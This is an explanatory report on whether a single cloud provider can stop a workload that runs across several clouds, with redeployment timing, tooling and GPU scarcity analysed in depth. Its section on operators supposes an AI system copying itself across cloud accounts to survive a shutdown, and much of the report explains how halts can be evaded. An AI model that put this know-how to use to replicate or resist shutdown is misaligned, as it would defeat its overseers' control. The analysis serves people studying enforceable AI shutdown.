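# Multi-cloud and hybrid deployments: can any one provider halt a workload that runs in several places?

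## What does it mean for a workload to run beyond one provider's reach?

Multi-cloud and hybrid deployments run software across computers that belong to different companies. An organisation might rent servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, keep a database on its own hardware, and manage them all together. Organisations usually do this for ordinary reasons, such as price, a merger or a regulator's rule about backups. But a cloud provider can stop only what runs on its own machines and under its own accounts. If the customer has another copy of the software elsewhere, that copy may keep running after the provider shuts down the first.

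Running software in several places is ordinarily a good thing, and customers pay extra for it. It becomes a problem when the software has to stop and stay stopped. The worrying case is an AI system that someone must shut down quickly, whether the people who run it help or object, and perhaps while the system itself resists. In this report, a workload is the running software together with the data, machines and network settings it needs. A party's reach is the set of machines and services on which its orders take effect. The problem arises because a workload can extend beyond any one company's reach.

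### What a customer rents

A provider is a company that rents out computing. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated this market, and its *Summary of final decision* (2025) describes the product as on-demand access to shared computing resources, so customers don't need to own the underlying hardware and software. AWS and Microsoft each held 30–40% of the market for raw computing in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google held 5–10%. The industry calls these three the hyperscalers. By subtraction, all other providers together held between 10% and 35%, which is still a large number of machines.

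A customer first opens an account, which links an identity, a means of payment, a set of permissions and everything the customer rents. Through the account, the customer might request ten virtual machines, each a slice of a physical server that behaves like an independent computer. The customer also picks a region, a cluster of the provider's data centres in one part of the world, such as London or northern Virginia. The control plane, the software that determines what runs where and how traffic reaches it, then automatically starts machines, replaces broken ones and adds more when demand rises. Both providers and customers run control planes, and a customer's own may direct machines at several providers.

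A workload that runs in several regions is not necessarily independent of its provider. Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centres, points out in *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) that an application spread over several regions can survive the failure of a data centre. But when a provider suspends an account, the suspension normally covers every region at once. A customer with copies in Dublin and Ohio, both rented from the same provider, is well protected against a fire but has almost no protection against that provider's decision to cut it off.

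How much the provider supplies also varies. The CMA's *Provisional decision report*, from January 2025, describes the usual layers. At the lowest layer, the customer rents bare infrastructure and controls the operating system, applications and data. At the next, the provider also runs the platform, including ready-made components that the customer's programmers build on. At the top, the customer uses a finished application. At higher layers, the customer loses more when the provider withdraws and can move less to a rival.

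A company can also run workloads on machines that no cloud provider controls. It can keep servers in its own building or use colocation, in which it owns the machines and a data centre operator supplies the space, power, cooling and network connections. The colocation operator can cut the power, but it has no cloud account to suspend and usually can't log in to the machines. A hybrid deployment combines a cloud provider with machines the customer owns or controls, while a multi-cloud deployment uses two or more cloud providers. Many organisations do both.

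### Four arrangements, and what a halt does to each

A halt is a deliberate act that stops a workload or cuts off something it needs to run. The effect of one provider's halt depends on what the customer has elsewhere at that moment.

Often a multi-cloud customer runs different applications on different clouds, so it has nothing elsewhere that could take over if one provider cut it off. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report* (2024) describes a transport company that ran its ticketing on AWS, to match the rest of the industry, and the contents of its old data centres on Microsoft's Azure. The two clouds had no need to exchange anything, and nobody at the firm had considered how they would. Each workload was wholly within one provider's reach. If AWS cut the company off, ticket sales would stop, and the Azure half would be of no immediate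 use.

A customer may instead keep backups of its data and code elsewhere, along with the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the workload is an AI system. Nothing runs from a backup, so the halt stops the workload completely, but the customer can rent machines from another provider and rebuild it, a process called redeployment. An AI start-up in the same interviews had prepared for this with infrastructure-as-code, files from which a tool can create machines and networks automatically. Its technology chief thought that two or three people could move the firm in a week, "theoretically". Such estimates may be too optimistic. An online retailer that did switch had expected the work to take a month, and it took about three.

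A standby elsewhere is a copy kept ready to take over, either running idle or switched off. A halt interrupts the workload until traffic moves to the standby. How long that takes depends on details such as how recent the standby's data are and where the switching mechanism runs. If the only control plane that can redirect traffic runs at the provider that ordered the halt, the standby may receive no traffic even though it is working.

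In an active-active arrangement, full copies of the workload serve users from several places at the same time. If one provider halts its copy, the workload loses capacity but keeps running. With two equal copies, half the machines remain, and users may notice only a slowdown. Google told the CMA that this sort of duplication is relatively uncommon, and that the customers who choose it want resilience for specific parts of their systems.

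Spreading a workload can also make it easier to stop. Some customers keep their data on one cloud and analyse them on another, so a single workload needs both. A halt by either provider may then break the workload, and the CMA lists multiple points of failure among the drawbacks of such integration. It also warns that the boundaries between the types of multi-cloud are blurred. One company may run its website active-active, back up its payroll and have no second copy of its research cluster. Whether it could survive a halt therefore has to be judged for each workload, rather than for the company as a whole.

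### The forms a halt can take

Suspending an account is the broadest action a cloud provider can take against a customer. It normally cuts off access to everything under the account, in every region, and stops the customer from renting more.

Stopping particular machines is narrower than suspending an account, and may achieve little on its own. The customer still has a working account, and the workload's control plane may detect that three machines have vanished and start three more within minutes, as it was designed to do. A lasting block is a halt that also prevents the same workload from starting again at that provider. Even a suspension is not a lasting block if the customer can open a second account under another name. A know-your-customer check, in which the provider verifies who is renting its machines, can help prevent this.

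Many organisations that use AI send requests to a model that a provider hosts, rather than running one themselves. The provider can withdraw that model, which leaves the customer's software running but with nothing to query until someone connects it to a different model or to another seller of the same one. Withdrawal has no effect on a customer that has the weights and suitable machines of its own.

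Last, whoever runs the building can cut the network or the power. Cutting the network effectively stops a service that answers users, but a training run with its data already on local disks could continue. Cutting the power stops everything but leaves the disks intact, and the owner of colocated machines can in principle move the machines and restart them elsewhere.

### Who is operating the workload

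The same halt can work against one operator and fail against another, and three kinds of operator matter.

The easy case is a company that obeys an order to halt its workload. It knows where its copies are, its staff have the passwords, and it can shut down machines that no provider could, including those in its own building. Contacting such a company may therefore stop more copies than a hyperscaler could alone. But failover systems are designed to keep software running when a provider disappears, and they generally can't distinguish a deliberate halt from an outage caused by a flood. An obedient company's systems can therefore restart the workload elsewhere before its staff have read the order.

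People who resist, whether criminals or a business that thinks the order unlawful, will treat the halt as an outage to recover from. They can restore backups, rent under other names or move to a provider in a country whose government did not ask for the halt. The provider can't count on them for a list of the remaining copies.

The third operator is an AI system acting for itself. If the system has access to cloud accounts and to its own weights, it could try to start copies of itself with the same tools that engineers use. It would still need somebody's money or credentials, and machines with accelerators, the specialised chips (such as GPUs) that do the arithmetic for AI models. Unusually, the workload and the operator are the same thing, so halting every running copy also ends the resistance, though someone else could still start the system again from stored weights. If the halt misses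 even one running copy, the operator is still active and may be forewarned.

### How common these arrangements are

The most quoted figures come from Flexera's annual survey, which covered 753 people who make decisions about cloud services for the *2026 State of the Cloud Report* (2026). It found that 73% of organisations combine public cloud with private cloud, meaning computing resources that only one customer uses, and that 33% use several of each. Flexera's *The new era of cloud* (2026) reports that hybrid use rose three percentage points in a year and multi-cloud use rose two. It adds that multi-cloud growth is often unintentional and may come from mergers, teams that choose separately, or inherited systems. Flexera sells tools for managing cloud costs, so it gains when customers believe their cloud use is hard to control. It is still probably right that the growth is often unintentional.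 This matters for whether one provider can halt a workload, because a company that gets its second cloud by buying a competitor does not thereby get a spare copy of its workloads.

The CMA distrusts surveys of this kind. Its *Appendix C*, on survey evidence, discusses Flexera's 2023 survey, in which 87% of respondents were multi-cloud. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, not a random sample. The 87% also included organisations with one public cloud and one private cloud, and some respondents may have counted two services running on the same provider's machines as multi-cloud.

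The CMA obtained customer lists from AWS, Microsoft and Google and matched the names. Its *Appendix I* reports that only 7.5% of customers used at least two of the three in 2023, but those customers accounted for about 41% of the spending because large organisations are more likely to use several clouds. Around 2% of customers that spent less than $10,000 a year used more than one cloud, compared with 50–60% of those that spent over $20 million. This difference largely explains why surveys report more multi-cloud use. Uptime Institute's *Cloud repatriation is overstated* (2025), for instance, reports that 62% of 173 organisations host applications with several providers, and organisations that answer questions about data centres are unlikely to be very small.

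Customers with two clouds put about 80% of their spending on the main one, on average. This suggests that full duplicates are not the norm, since two equal copies should cost roughly the same. The matching misses companies that appear under unrelated names, relies on an assumption about customers of smaller providers, and cannot distinguish a firm with tightly connected clouds from one whose subsidiaries use different clouds without coordinating.

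Using several clouds rarely means that one workload can move between them. Google told the CMA that the most common form of multi-cloud is siloed use, with different workloads on different clouds and little or no connection between them, and the regulator notes that splitting a single workload across providers is rarer. In an older edition of Flexera's survey, from 2024, 57% of respondents had applications siloed on different clouds, up from 44% the year before, as BetaNews reported in *Managing spending is the biggest cloud challenge*. The other leading use was disaster recovery and failover between clouds, so a real minority may have standbys of some sort, although the survey doesn't show that the failover works. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a given year, which it blames on fees for moving data out, incompatible features and a shortage of staff who know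 more than one system. Some of these obstacles may ease, because Amazon and Microsoft have agreed to act on the fees and incompatibilities for UK customers, according to *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, by the law firm Steptoe. Changes that make it easier to switch also help customers whose provider has cut them off.

All these numbers describe business computing in general, and AI development may move between providers more easily. One technology firm in the CMA's customer interviews kept its production system on Google Cloud but let its researchers train models on half a dozen clouds, including some obscure ones. "Wherever we find the cheapest GPUs we will go," its representative said. The start-up with the week-long fallback plan also had software that sent AI jobs to whichever provider had machines free at a good price. If one provider halted a job,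 such software would presumably send it to the next provider, much as it would if a data centre were full. Two interviews are thin evidence, but the market is moving in a direction that suits such customers. In Foundry's 2026 survey *Cloud growing pains*, 14% of 527 people involved in buying cloud services already used a "neocloud", a specialist provider that rents out GPUs for AI, and another 27% were trying one out.

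## How is a workload rebuilt on another provider?

A customer that loses its provider and has no standby must rebuild the workload from its parts. The difficulty depends on which parts the customer can still access and how much of the old setup worked only at the old provider.

Suppose a small company serves an AI model to paying users at chat.example.com. It rents a machine with one GPU from provider A, say AWS. It started from a model whose weights anyone may download and trained it further on its own data, so nobody else has its version. Provider A then suspends the company's account, and the company sets out to rebuild the service on provider B, say Google Cloud.

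### From text files to a running service

The engineers begin with their infrastructure-as-code, which here is a few text files describing a GPU machine, a storage bucket for the weights, a permission that lets the machine read the bucket, and a firewall rule that lets users in. They wrote the files for Terraform, a widely used tool. OpenTofu, its open-source offshoot, uses the same language and would work equally well.

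The tool keeps a record, called the state, of everything it has created. When an engineer runs the tool, it compares the files with the record and with what exists at the provider, then prints a plan of what to create, change or delete. Once the engineer approves the plan, the tool carries it out in a workable order, creating the bucket before the permission that refers to it. *Terraform* (2022), a paper on the tool's design, explains that a plug-in for each provider translates the planned actions into requests to that provider's interface.

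At B the record starts out empty, so the plan is to create everything. The old record may have been stored in a bucket at A, but losing it does little harm because it mostly lists machines the company can no longer reach. Somebody still has to run the tool, or have set up a system that runs it.

The company now has a machine with nothing on it. The company's software comes as a container image, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on any suitable machine. Images are kept in a registry, an online storage service. If the company's only registry is at A, the suspension has also cut off access to the image, and the engineers must rebuild it from the source code.

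The next step is to restore the model's weights. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a laptop. If the company has a copy outside A, uploading it to B is routine, though the largest models take longer. If the only copy is in A's bucket, the company can go back to the public model but loses its own training, which infrastructure code can't recreate.

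The service also needs secrets: the database password, the key for the payment company, and the certificate that lets browsers connect securely. The engineers can issue most of these again, but encryption keys are harder to replace. If A's key service holds the only key to a backup, the backup is useless once A refuses to decrypt it, wherever the file is stored.

Finally, the engineers send users to the new machine. The domain name system, the internet's directory, turns chat.example.com into a numeric address, and the engineers replace A's address with B's. Some users will go to the old address for a while because their networks store earlier answers. If A also runs the company's directory entries, the engineers first have to move those to another host.

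A company can have a perfect description of its machines and still fail to rebuild, because the suspension also cut off its access to the image, the weights or the keys. A provider's halt is much more likely to last if the customer keeps all of these with that provider.

### Does the same code work at both providers?

The 2022 paper describes infrastructure created with Terraform as "agnostic of the underlying provider". People who like the tool sometimes go further and claim that their code redeploys anywhere. This is roughly what happens to the example company's files:

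| Part of the description | At provider A | At provider B | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | `aws_instance` | `google_compute_instance` | Rewrite |
| Machine size | `instance_type = "g5.xlarge"` | `machine_type = "g2-standard-4"` | Pick the nearest match, which has a different GPU |
| Bucket for weights | `aws_s3_bucket` | `google_storage_bucket` | Rewrite |
| Permission to read the bucket | `aws_iam_role` plus a policy | `google_service_account` plus a grant | Redesign |
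| Firewall rule | `aws_security_group` | `google_compute_firewall` | Rewrite |
| Container and its basic settings | Same image | Same image | Keep |
| Public name | chat.example.com | chat.example.com | Keep, and change the address behind it |

Both columns use the same language and the same routine of planning and applying, but the infrastructure described differs in almost every line. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *SkyPilot* that Terraform manages resources on many clouds but still requires each provider's own interfaces.

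In *Towards Global Multi-Cloud Strategies*, Zizler, Prieß and Neumann (2026) built a small application for internet-connected devices on AWS, then rebuilt it on Alibaba Cloud, the largest provider in mainland China. They used each provider's own tool and also a shared one, a version of Terraform's system that lets engineers write in Python and runs on OpenTofu. Even with the shared tool, every resource in the Alibaba version needed changes specific to that provider, though many were small, such as different parameters or a different syntax for permissions. The shared-tool code came to 184 lines for AWS and 143 for Alibaba Cloud.

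Once Zizler and colleagues had the code, deployment with the shared tool took 71 seconds on AWS and 19 on Alibaba Cloud. The 19 seconds excludes part of the move. Alibaba Cloud had no full equivalent of the AWS service that manages connected devices, so they installed an open-source substitute on a rented machine and wrote a small server to connect it to the rest of the application. They left that part out of the comparison because automating it would have required a lot of custom scripting. The application was also tiny. It relied heavily on ready-made services, which are harder to move than plain machines, so the example company would probably have an easier time.

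"Redeploys anywhere" is therefore close to true for a customer that has already written and tested its files for provider B, but a customer with files only for provider A still has some programming to do, though perhaps not much. This difference matters a great deal when judging whether a halt will hold.

Many customers don't have complete infrastructure-as-code files even for their original provider. In a 2025 survey by Firefly, which sells tools for managing such code, only 6% of practitioners reported that their code covered everything they ran, according to *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026). A low figure helps Firefly sell its tools, so the true share may be higher. A customer who opened a firewall port by hand and didn't record it will discover during the rebuild that the files leave it out.

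Rebuilding can become routine for a company that does it often. *Reverse Migration of Cloud Applications to On-premises* (Jindal, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes how their firm, Tursio, develops an application on AWS and converts it to run on customers' own machines. Tursio replaced Amazon's storage with local files that the application accesses through the same programming commands, and Amazon's hosted database with the open-source program on which it runs. It releases a new version every three weeks, after a week of testing. User login and the AI models proved too complex or costly to reproduce, so the application uses the customer's Microsoft account for both. Amazon cannot halt the rebuilt copy, but the copy would lose its AI if Microsoft withdrew the models, unless the customer had set it up to use models of its own.

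### What Kubernetes adds

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. An engineer might give it a file with instructions to keep three copies of an image running, each with a GPU. Kubernetes continuously checks the cluster and replaces any copy that fails. All three hyperscalers sell it as a service, so if the example company had used Kubernetes at A, it could reuse the file at B almost unchanged.

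The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, certifies that each vendor's version supports the required commands. *The Substitution Escrow Threshold* (2026), an analysis of when buyers can rely on claims of compatibility, accepts the certificate as real evidence but warns that it covers only the core. Outside the core, a working system relies on permissions, storage drivers, secret stores and load balancers (which spread user requests over several machines), and some of these work with only one provider. At B, the company's containers might start properly and then fail to read the weights, because the permission that gave them access was specific to Amazon.

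*Hydra* (Alsaadi, Jha and Turilli, 2024) shows that containers can run across several providers, but the services used to run them still differ. The software distributed up to 64,000 small container tasks across AWS, Azure and two American research clouds, and the containers ran on all four. The researchers used Amazon's Kubernetes service on AWS, Microsoft's on Azure and a custom setup on the research clouds. Because the aim was to measure overhead, the tasks did nothing and needed none of the storage and permissions that usually cause trouble. The researchers later ran a real sea-level model on a mixture of cloud machines and a supercomputer.

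### Can an AI system do the rewriting?

There is little direct evidence on how well language models can translate one provider's files into another's, though they seem suited to this tedious work. In *Enhancing LLM-Based IaC Transformation Accuracy Using an AST-Based Approach*, a short conference paper from December 2025, Kim, Kim and colleagues had a model translate Terraform files from AWS to Azure. When they gave the model the original files, deployment consistently failed. In one case, the model attached labels to a message queue, which AWS allows but the Azure version did not. When they first converted each file into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the code, the translation deployed successfully. The paper shows that structure helps, but it gives no success rates and doesn't name the model, so it provides little evidence of how often translation works.

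In other studies, models write infrastructure code from requests in plain English. This is hard partly because Terraform has over 1,000 resource types for AWS alone. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4 solved 19% of Terraform tasks, compared with 87% of ordinary Python tasks. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far better. *Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test from Amazon researchers, found that models wrote valid syntax more than 95% of the time, but that getting the code to do what the request meant remained harder.

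Microsoft (2026) described an AI tool, Git-Ape, planning an application's move to Azure. A review of the first plan found faults serious enough to block it, including a storage layer the application didn't need. The tool had begun by writing Terraform, but when a human reviewer told it to write whatever was most efficient, it switched to Bicep, which works only on Azure, and produced a template of about 80 lines. If an AI can write new code for each destination on demand, it matters less whether the customer has prepared portable code.

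The software may also need rewriting if B offers a different kind of accelerator. *XStack* (2026) gave AI agents complete machine-learning projects to move to TPUs, Google's AI chips, with a TPU to test on. The agents succeeded in 30 of 140 attempts. In a second phase, they were told more precisely which experiment to reproduce, and the total rose to 44, or 31%. Claude Opus 5 did much better than the rest, succeeding in 12 of 20 attempts in the first phase. These projects involved training, but software that serves a finished model is usually easier to move, because popular serving programs already run on several kinds of chip.

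A current model could probably translate files as short as the example company's if it could run the tool, read the errors and try again. None of these studies measures how often that works.

### Software that picks the cloud

Chasins, Cheung and colleagues (2022), a group at Berkeley, argued in *The Sky Above The Clouds* that the big providers would never adopt a common standard, because it would help their customers leave. Standardising everything was close to impossible anyway, since AWS alone had over 200 services. The group instead proposed an intercloud broker, a program that sits between customers and clouds and chooses the provider for the customer. They called the result Sky Computing.

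A customer gives the broker a job and some requirements, such as a maximum price or a country where the data must stay. The broker has a catalogue of what each cloud offers and how to start it. An optimiser picks the clouds and may split one job between them. Another component rents the machines, and a third runs the job and restarts whatever fails. If the chosen cloud has no machines free, the optimiser can make a new plan.

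Chasins and colleagues designed that last step for shortages, but it would work just as well when a provider refuses to rent to a suspended customer. They called Sky Computing "not a panacea" and expected many jobs to run on several clouds but not on every one.

Yang and colleagues built the working version, SkyPilot, for batch jobs, which run until they finish, such as training runs. The example company would write a short file that specifies the GPU it needs and the command to run. SkyPilot's catalogue and code supply the parts that differ between A and B, so much of the rewriting in the table is already done. The company still needs working credentials at B beforehand, because SkyPilot can't open an account for it.

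Most users presumably install SkyPilot to save money. Its makers claim that choosing the cheapest location roughly halves the bill, and that spot machines cut it by a factor of three to six. Spot machines are spare capacity that a provider rents out at a discount and can take back at short notice. Yang and colleagues describe a biology workload on 24 of Google's spot machines in which Google took machines back 319 times in eight days. Each interruption was a small halt by the provider that SkyPilot had to work around.

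Mao, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *SkyServe*, extended SkyPilot to the example company's situation, where a model has to answer users all day. They found that after AWS took back one spot GPU machine in a data-centre zone, it took back another in the same zone within five minutes in 83–97% of cases. Interruptions in different regions showed little connection. SkyServe therefore spreads copies of the model over regions and clouds, rents a few more than it needs, and uses full-price machines when the cheaper spot machines run out. It cost 43% less on average than using only full-price machines, and typical response times were 2.3 times better than with the other systems they tested. Starting a new copy of a seven-billion-parameter model took about three minutes on AWS, not counting the time to find a free GPU.

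These results are good evidence that software can work around the loss of machines without human help, but weaker evidence that it can work around a suspension. A provider that takes back a spot machine will still rent the customer another one, perhaps in a different region, whereas a suspended customer loses everything at that provider at once. SkyServe could still start copies at B only if the weights and the program that manages the copies were outside A.

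### Keeping a second provider ready

Slack, the workplace messaging company, avoids most of the rebuilding because it already uses a second provider. Its engineers describe the change in *Slack AI: The Path to Multi-Cloud*. In 2023 they ran the models behind features such as channel summaries on GPU machines at AWS. In 2024 they moved to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and by early 2026 they had added Vertex AI, Google's equivalent. They reasoned that backups inside AWS would not help if all of AWS failed, and they also wanted models that only one cloud sold.

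A routing layer decides where each request goes. Every feature has a preferred model and at least one backup. The system monitors each model for errors and slow answers, and automatically switches traffic to a backup when either gets bad enough. It then sends the preferred model a few requests and gradually restores its traffic if the answers are good. Another layer translates each provider's error messages into a common form, so that the system handles "Rate Limit Exceeded" from one cloud and "Throttling Exception" from another in the same way. Slack also had to set up a way to log in to Google without stored passwords, build its own monitoring across both clouds, and get approval from its legal, security and compliance teams.

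If AWS suspended the account for these models, the switch would presumably trip as it would in an outage, and users might not notice. Slack says its system can reroute traffic if a whole cloud fails, but it doesn't report having had to do so.

The surviving feature would also differ from the one that stopped, since a summary might come from another company's model. In the early AWS setup, Slack had no access to the weights of the commercial models it used, so it couldn't have restarted a withdrawn model on its own. A halt aimed at one dangerous model could therefore stop that model while the feature built on it kept running.

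Keeping full copies in two clouds means constantly moving data between them, and the public internet is an unpredictable way to do it. Large customers have long bought private lines instead, which could take weeks to set up. At the end of November 2025, Amazon and Google announced a joint alternative that they said would let customers create a private link between the two clouds in minutes. Amazon calls its side AWS Interconnect – multicloud, and Google calls its side Cross-Cloud Interconnect. It started as a preview in a few regions. The companies published the specification so that other providers could join, and Amazon said Azure would follow in 2026.

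Such a link makes it easier to keep a current copy at B before anything goes wrong. It probably doesn't help a customer that waits until A has suspended its account, because one end of the link belongs to that account, which also holds the weights. The link also gives A some evidence that the customer has an account at B, which A might not otherwise have.

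## How quickly, and how completely, can a workload come back?

A company that keeps its code, weights and keys outside provider A can rebuild its service on provider B, but the service is down in the meantime. A person or monitoring program has to notice the halt, and then the company has to obtain machines, move its data, start the software and redirect its users.

Obtaining machines and moving data can happen in parallel. The company can copy its weights into a storage bucket at B while it is still looking for GPUs, so it waits only for whichever takes longer. The other parts mostly happen in order:

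return time = noticing + the longer of (obtaining machines, moving data) + starting + redirecting

The small company with the 14-gigabyte model might recover in about 15 minutes, using invented but plausible times. Its monitoring detects within two minutes that A has stopped responding. B has a free GPU and supplies it in five minutes. The weights transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 11 seconds, which adds almost nothing to the wait. The software starts in three minutes, roughly what Mao and colleagues measured for a model of this size, and most users reach the new address within another five.

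If B has no free GPU and needs three weeks to find one, the return time becomes three weeks and ten minutes, and shortening the ten minutes will not help much. In 2026, the longest delay for AI workloads usually comes from getting accelerators. Ordinary business software runs on plentiful processors, so its longest delay is more likely to come from the data or from rewriting code.

### Moving the data

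Transfer time is the size of the data in bits, at eight bits per byte, divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte (TB), or eight trillion bits. Sending it at 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds.

| What moves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a one-trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
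| Training checkpoint of the same model | 12 TB | 2 hours 40 minutes | 16 minutes |
| A large organisation's data | 1 petabyte (1,000 TB) | 9 days | 22 hours |

A checkpoint is a saved snapshot from which training can resume. It is bigger than the finished model because a common training method stores each parameter in four bytes, plus two running averages of four bytes each. These transfer times assume that the connection runs at its full rated speed throughout. At half that speed, a transfer takes twice as long.

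Even a very large model can therefore be moved in about an hour. A petabyte of customer records takes much longer, but an organisation can avoid the delay by copying the records to B in advance, while it can still reach them at A, and then sending only the changes.

Cloud providers charge customers to move data out. Amazon's list price starts at about nine cents a gigabyte and falls with volume, so moving a terabyte costs about $90 and a petabyte about $54,000. The petabyte fee is less than the cost of renting 1,000 GPUs for a day. These fees do more to discourage customers from continuously synchronizing data between two clouds than to stop them from leaving in an emergency. Since early 2024, all three hyperscalers have waived the fees for customers who leave permanently.

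Under the European Union's Data Act, whose rules on switching cloud providers took effect in September 2025, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the provider until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. The provider can require at most two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

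This timetable suits a planned departure but is far too slow for a company whose service is down. The Act also gives its rights to customers who choose to switch, which makes it a poor fit for a customer whose provider has dropped it. The Act probably affects halts indirectly. If leaving is cheap and providers have to make it easier, more customers will have tested the move before they need it.

### The restored share

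Large workloads usually come back part by part, but a return time is based on a workload being either up or down. The restored share measures how much has come back. It is the workload's computing capacity at a given time after the halt, divided by its capacity before the halt.

In an invented example, an AI company runs 1,000 accelerators, with 500 at the first provider, 300 at the second and 200 at the third. The first provider halts everything it runs for the company. The company has 100 spare accelerators reserved elsewhere and can rent 50 more each day.

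| Time after the halt | Accelerators running | Restored share |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 500 | 50% |
| Once the reserve starts | 600 | 60% |
| 1 day | 650 | 65% |
| 4 days | 800 | 80% |
| 8 days | 1,000 | 100% |

After *d* days the share is (600 + 50*d*) / 1,000, until it reaches 100%. If each day's 50 accelerators arrive at the end of that day, the company is 400 short on the first day, 350 on the second, and so on down to 50 on the eighth. That adds up to 1,800 accelerator-days. Losing a provider that held half the company's capacity therefore sets it back by less than two days of normal work, assuming that the work splits neatly and that no other provider halts in the meantime.

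The result depends heavily on how many machines the company can rent each day. If it can rent five a day instead of 50, full recovery takes 80 days. If it can't rent any, the share stays at 60% for as long as the halt lasts.

### How scarce are accelerators?

Finding 50 GPUs a day would have been a very good result in the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand capacity, rented by the hour without a contract, had sold out for every type of GPU. The firm had trouble finding even 64 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips, and half the providers it asked had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. The price table in the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks short-term capacity as sold out from February to April.

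SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps AI companies find machines, so it gains from interest in the shortage. But OpenAI, a buyer, was also struggling to find capacity. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent a lot of time looking for "any last-minute compute available", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. A company that had just lost its provider would presumably have had more trouble than OpenAI.

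The evidence for the autumn is less direct, because it consists mainly of prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites October figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100. The exact price level is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Still, H200 and B200 rents would not have more than doubled if many machines were idle. Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs, advises customers who need an H100 or better to plan weeks or months ahead.

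Sellers have also changed their terms. Toward the end of 2025 CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years, up from one. Its rival Nebius told investors in November 2026 that customers had signed longer deals at higher prices and paid more up front. Those prepayments more than covered the capital spending tied to the contracts, according to CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026). A company that needs 500 GPUs only for the month it expects a dispute with provider A to last may find that nobody will rent them for so short a term.

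Scarcity slows some operators more than others. A business that expects its old provider to take it back will hesitate to sign a three-year contract, and may wait instead. An operator that cares more about running its workload than about money can outbid others. During the spring shortage, SemiAnalysis found customers paying $14 an hour for a single B200 on Amazon's spot market. It also found renters subdividing their clusters and subletting the pieces. Subletting makes a halt harder to enforce, because the provider knows its tenant but may know nothing about the subtenant.

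A halt doesn't make accelerators scarcer overall. When provider A cuts off a customer with 500 of them, it will want to rent those 500 to somebody else. Some of the new tenants will have come from other providers, and the halted customer can rent the capacity they gave up there.

### Quotas, chip types and idle reserves

Even when a provider has machines available, a customer can rent only as many of each type as its account's quotas allow. Hyperscalers typically set a new account's quota for the most powerful GPUs at or near zero until the customer asks for more and a person or program approves the request. Quotas are one of the more promising ways to slow redeployment, because they already exist and most restrict customers the provider doesn't know. They will barely affect a customer that opened its account at B years ago and had its quota raised then.

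A quota doesn't reserve capacity, though. Slack, a large and established Amazon customer, projected its needs several weeks ahead to give its account team time to secure capacity. When it later moved some features to on-demand service, it accepted that Amazon would no longer hold particular hardware for it. A standby that relies on B's on-demand pool could start and then be unable to get capacity, especially if many of A's customers move to B at the same time.

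The replacement chips may also be of a different kind. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard machine with eight of them holds 640 gigabytes, and a one-terabyte model needs two such machines. Eight B200s hold more than 1,400 gigabytes, so one machine is enough. Counting accelerators, as the invented example does, gives only a rough idea of capacity. A move from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips may also mean porting the software, which the agents in *XStack* usually failed to do. Runpod points out that customers who can use several types of GPU have a much better chance of finding some. A company that has already ported its software to several kinds of chip can use whichever of those chips are available.

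The surest way to avoid all this is to pay for a reserve before anything goes wrong. At $2.74 an hour, 100 idle H100s cost about $2.4 million a year, which in the invented example buys an immediate rise from 50% to 60%. Slack found even ordinary spare capacity expensive. To handle the American morning rush, it had to pay for capacity under commitments of one to six months, though that capacity sat underused at night and on weekends. It moved much of its work to on-demand service partly to avoid this expense. Such cost pressure makes halts more effective, because a company that has cut its spare capacity has less to fall back on.

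A reserve doesn't have to be idle, however. A company can run experiments on it and drop them when a provider disappears.

### Serving a model and training one

The arithmetic so far assumes that half the accelerators do half the work. This is nearly true for serving a model. Each copy answers its own requests without communicating with the others, so a company can run one on eight GPUs in Finland and another on sixteen in Texas. Even small amounts of capacity are useful, and the share of capacity restored is a fair guide to how many users the company can serve.

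When developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, thousands of chips work on the same model, each with its own slice of the data. After every step, the chips combine their corrections to the model. For a one-trillion-parameter model at two bytes per correction, that is two terabytes, which takes 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, while the step itself might take ten seconds. Developers therefore prefer clusters with extremely fast internal networks. SemiAnalysis describes AI labs signing four- and five-year deals for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, which is about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

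If the provider of such a cluster halts a training run, renting 50 GPUs a day elsewhere is nearly useless. The developer needs another big cluster to resume from the last checkpoint, and until it finds one, little or none of the run is restored.

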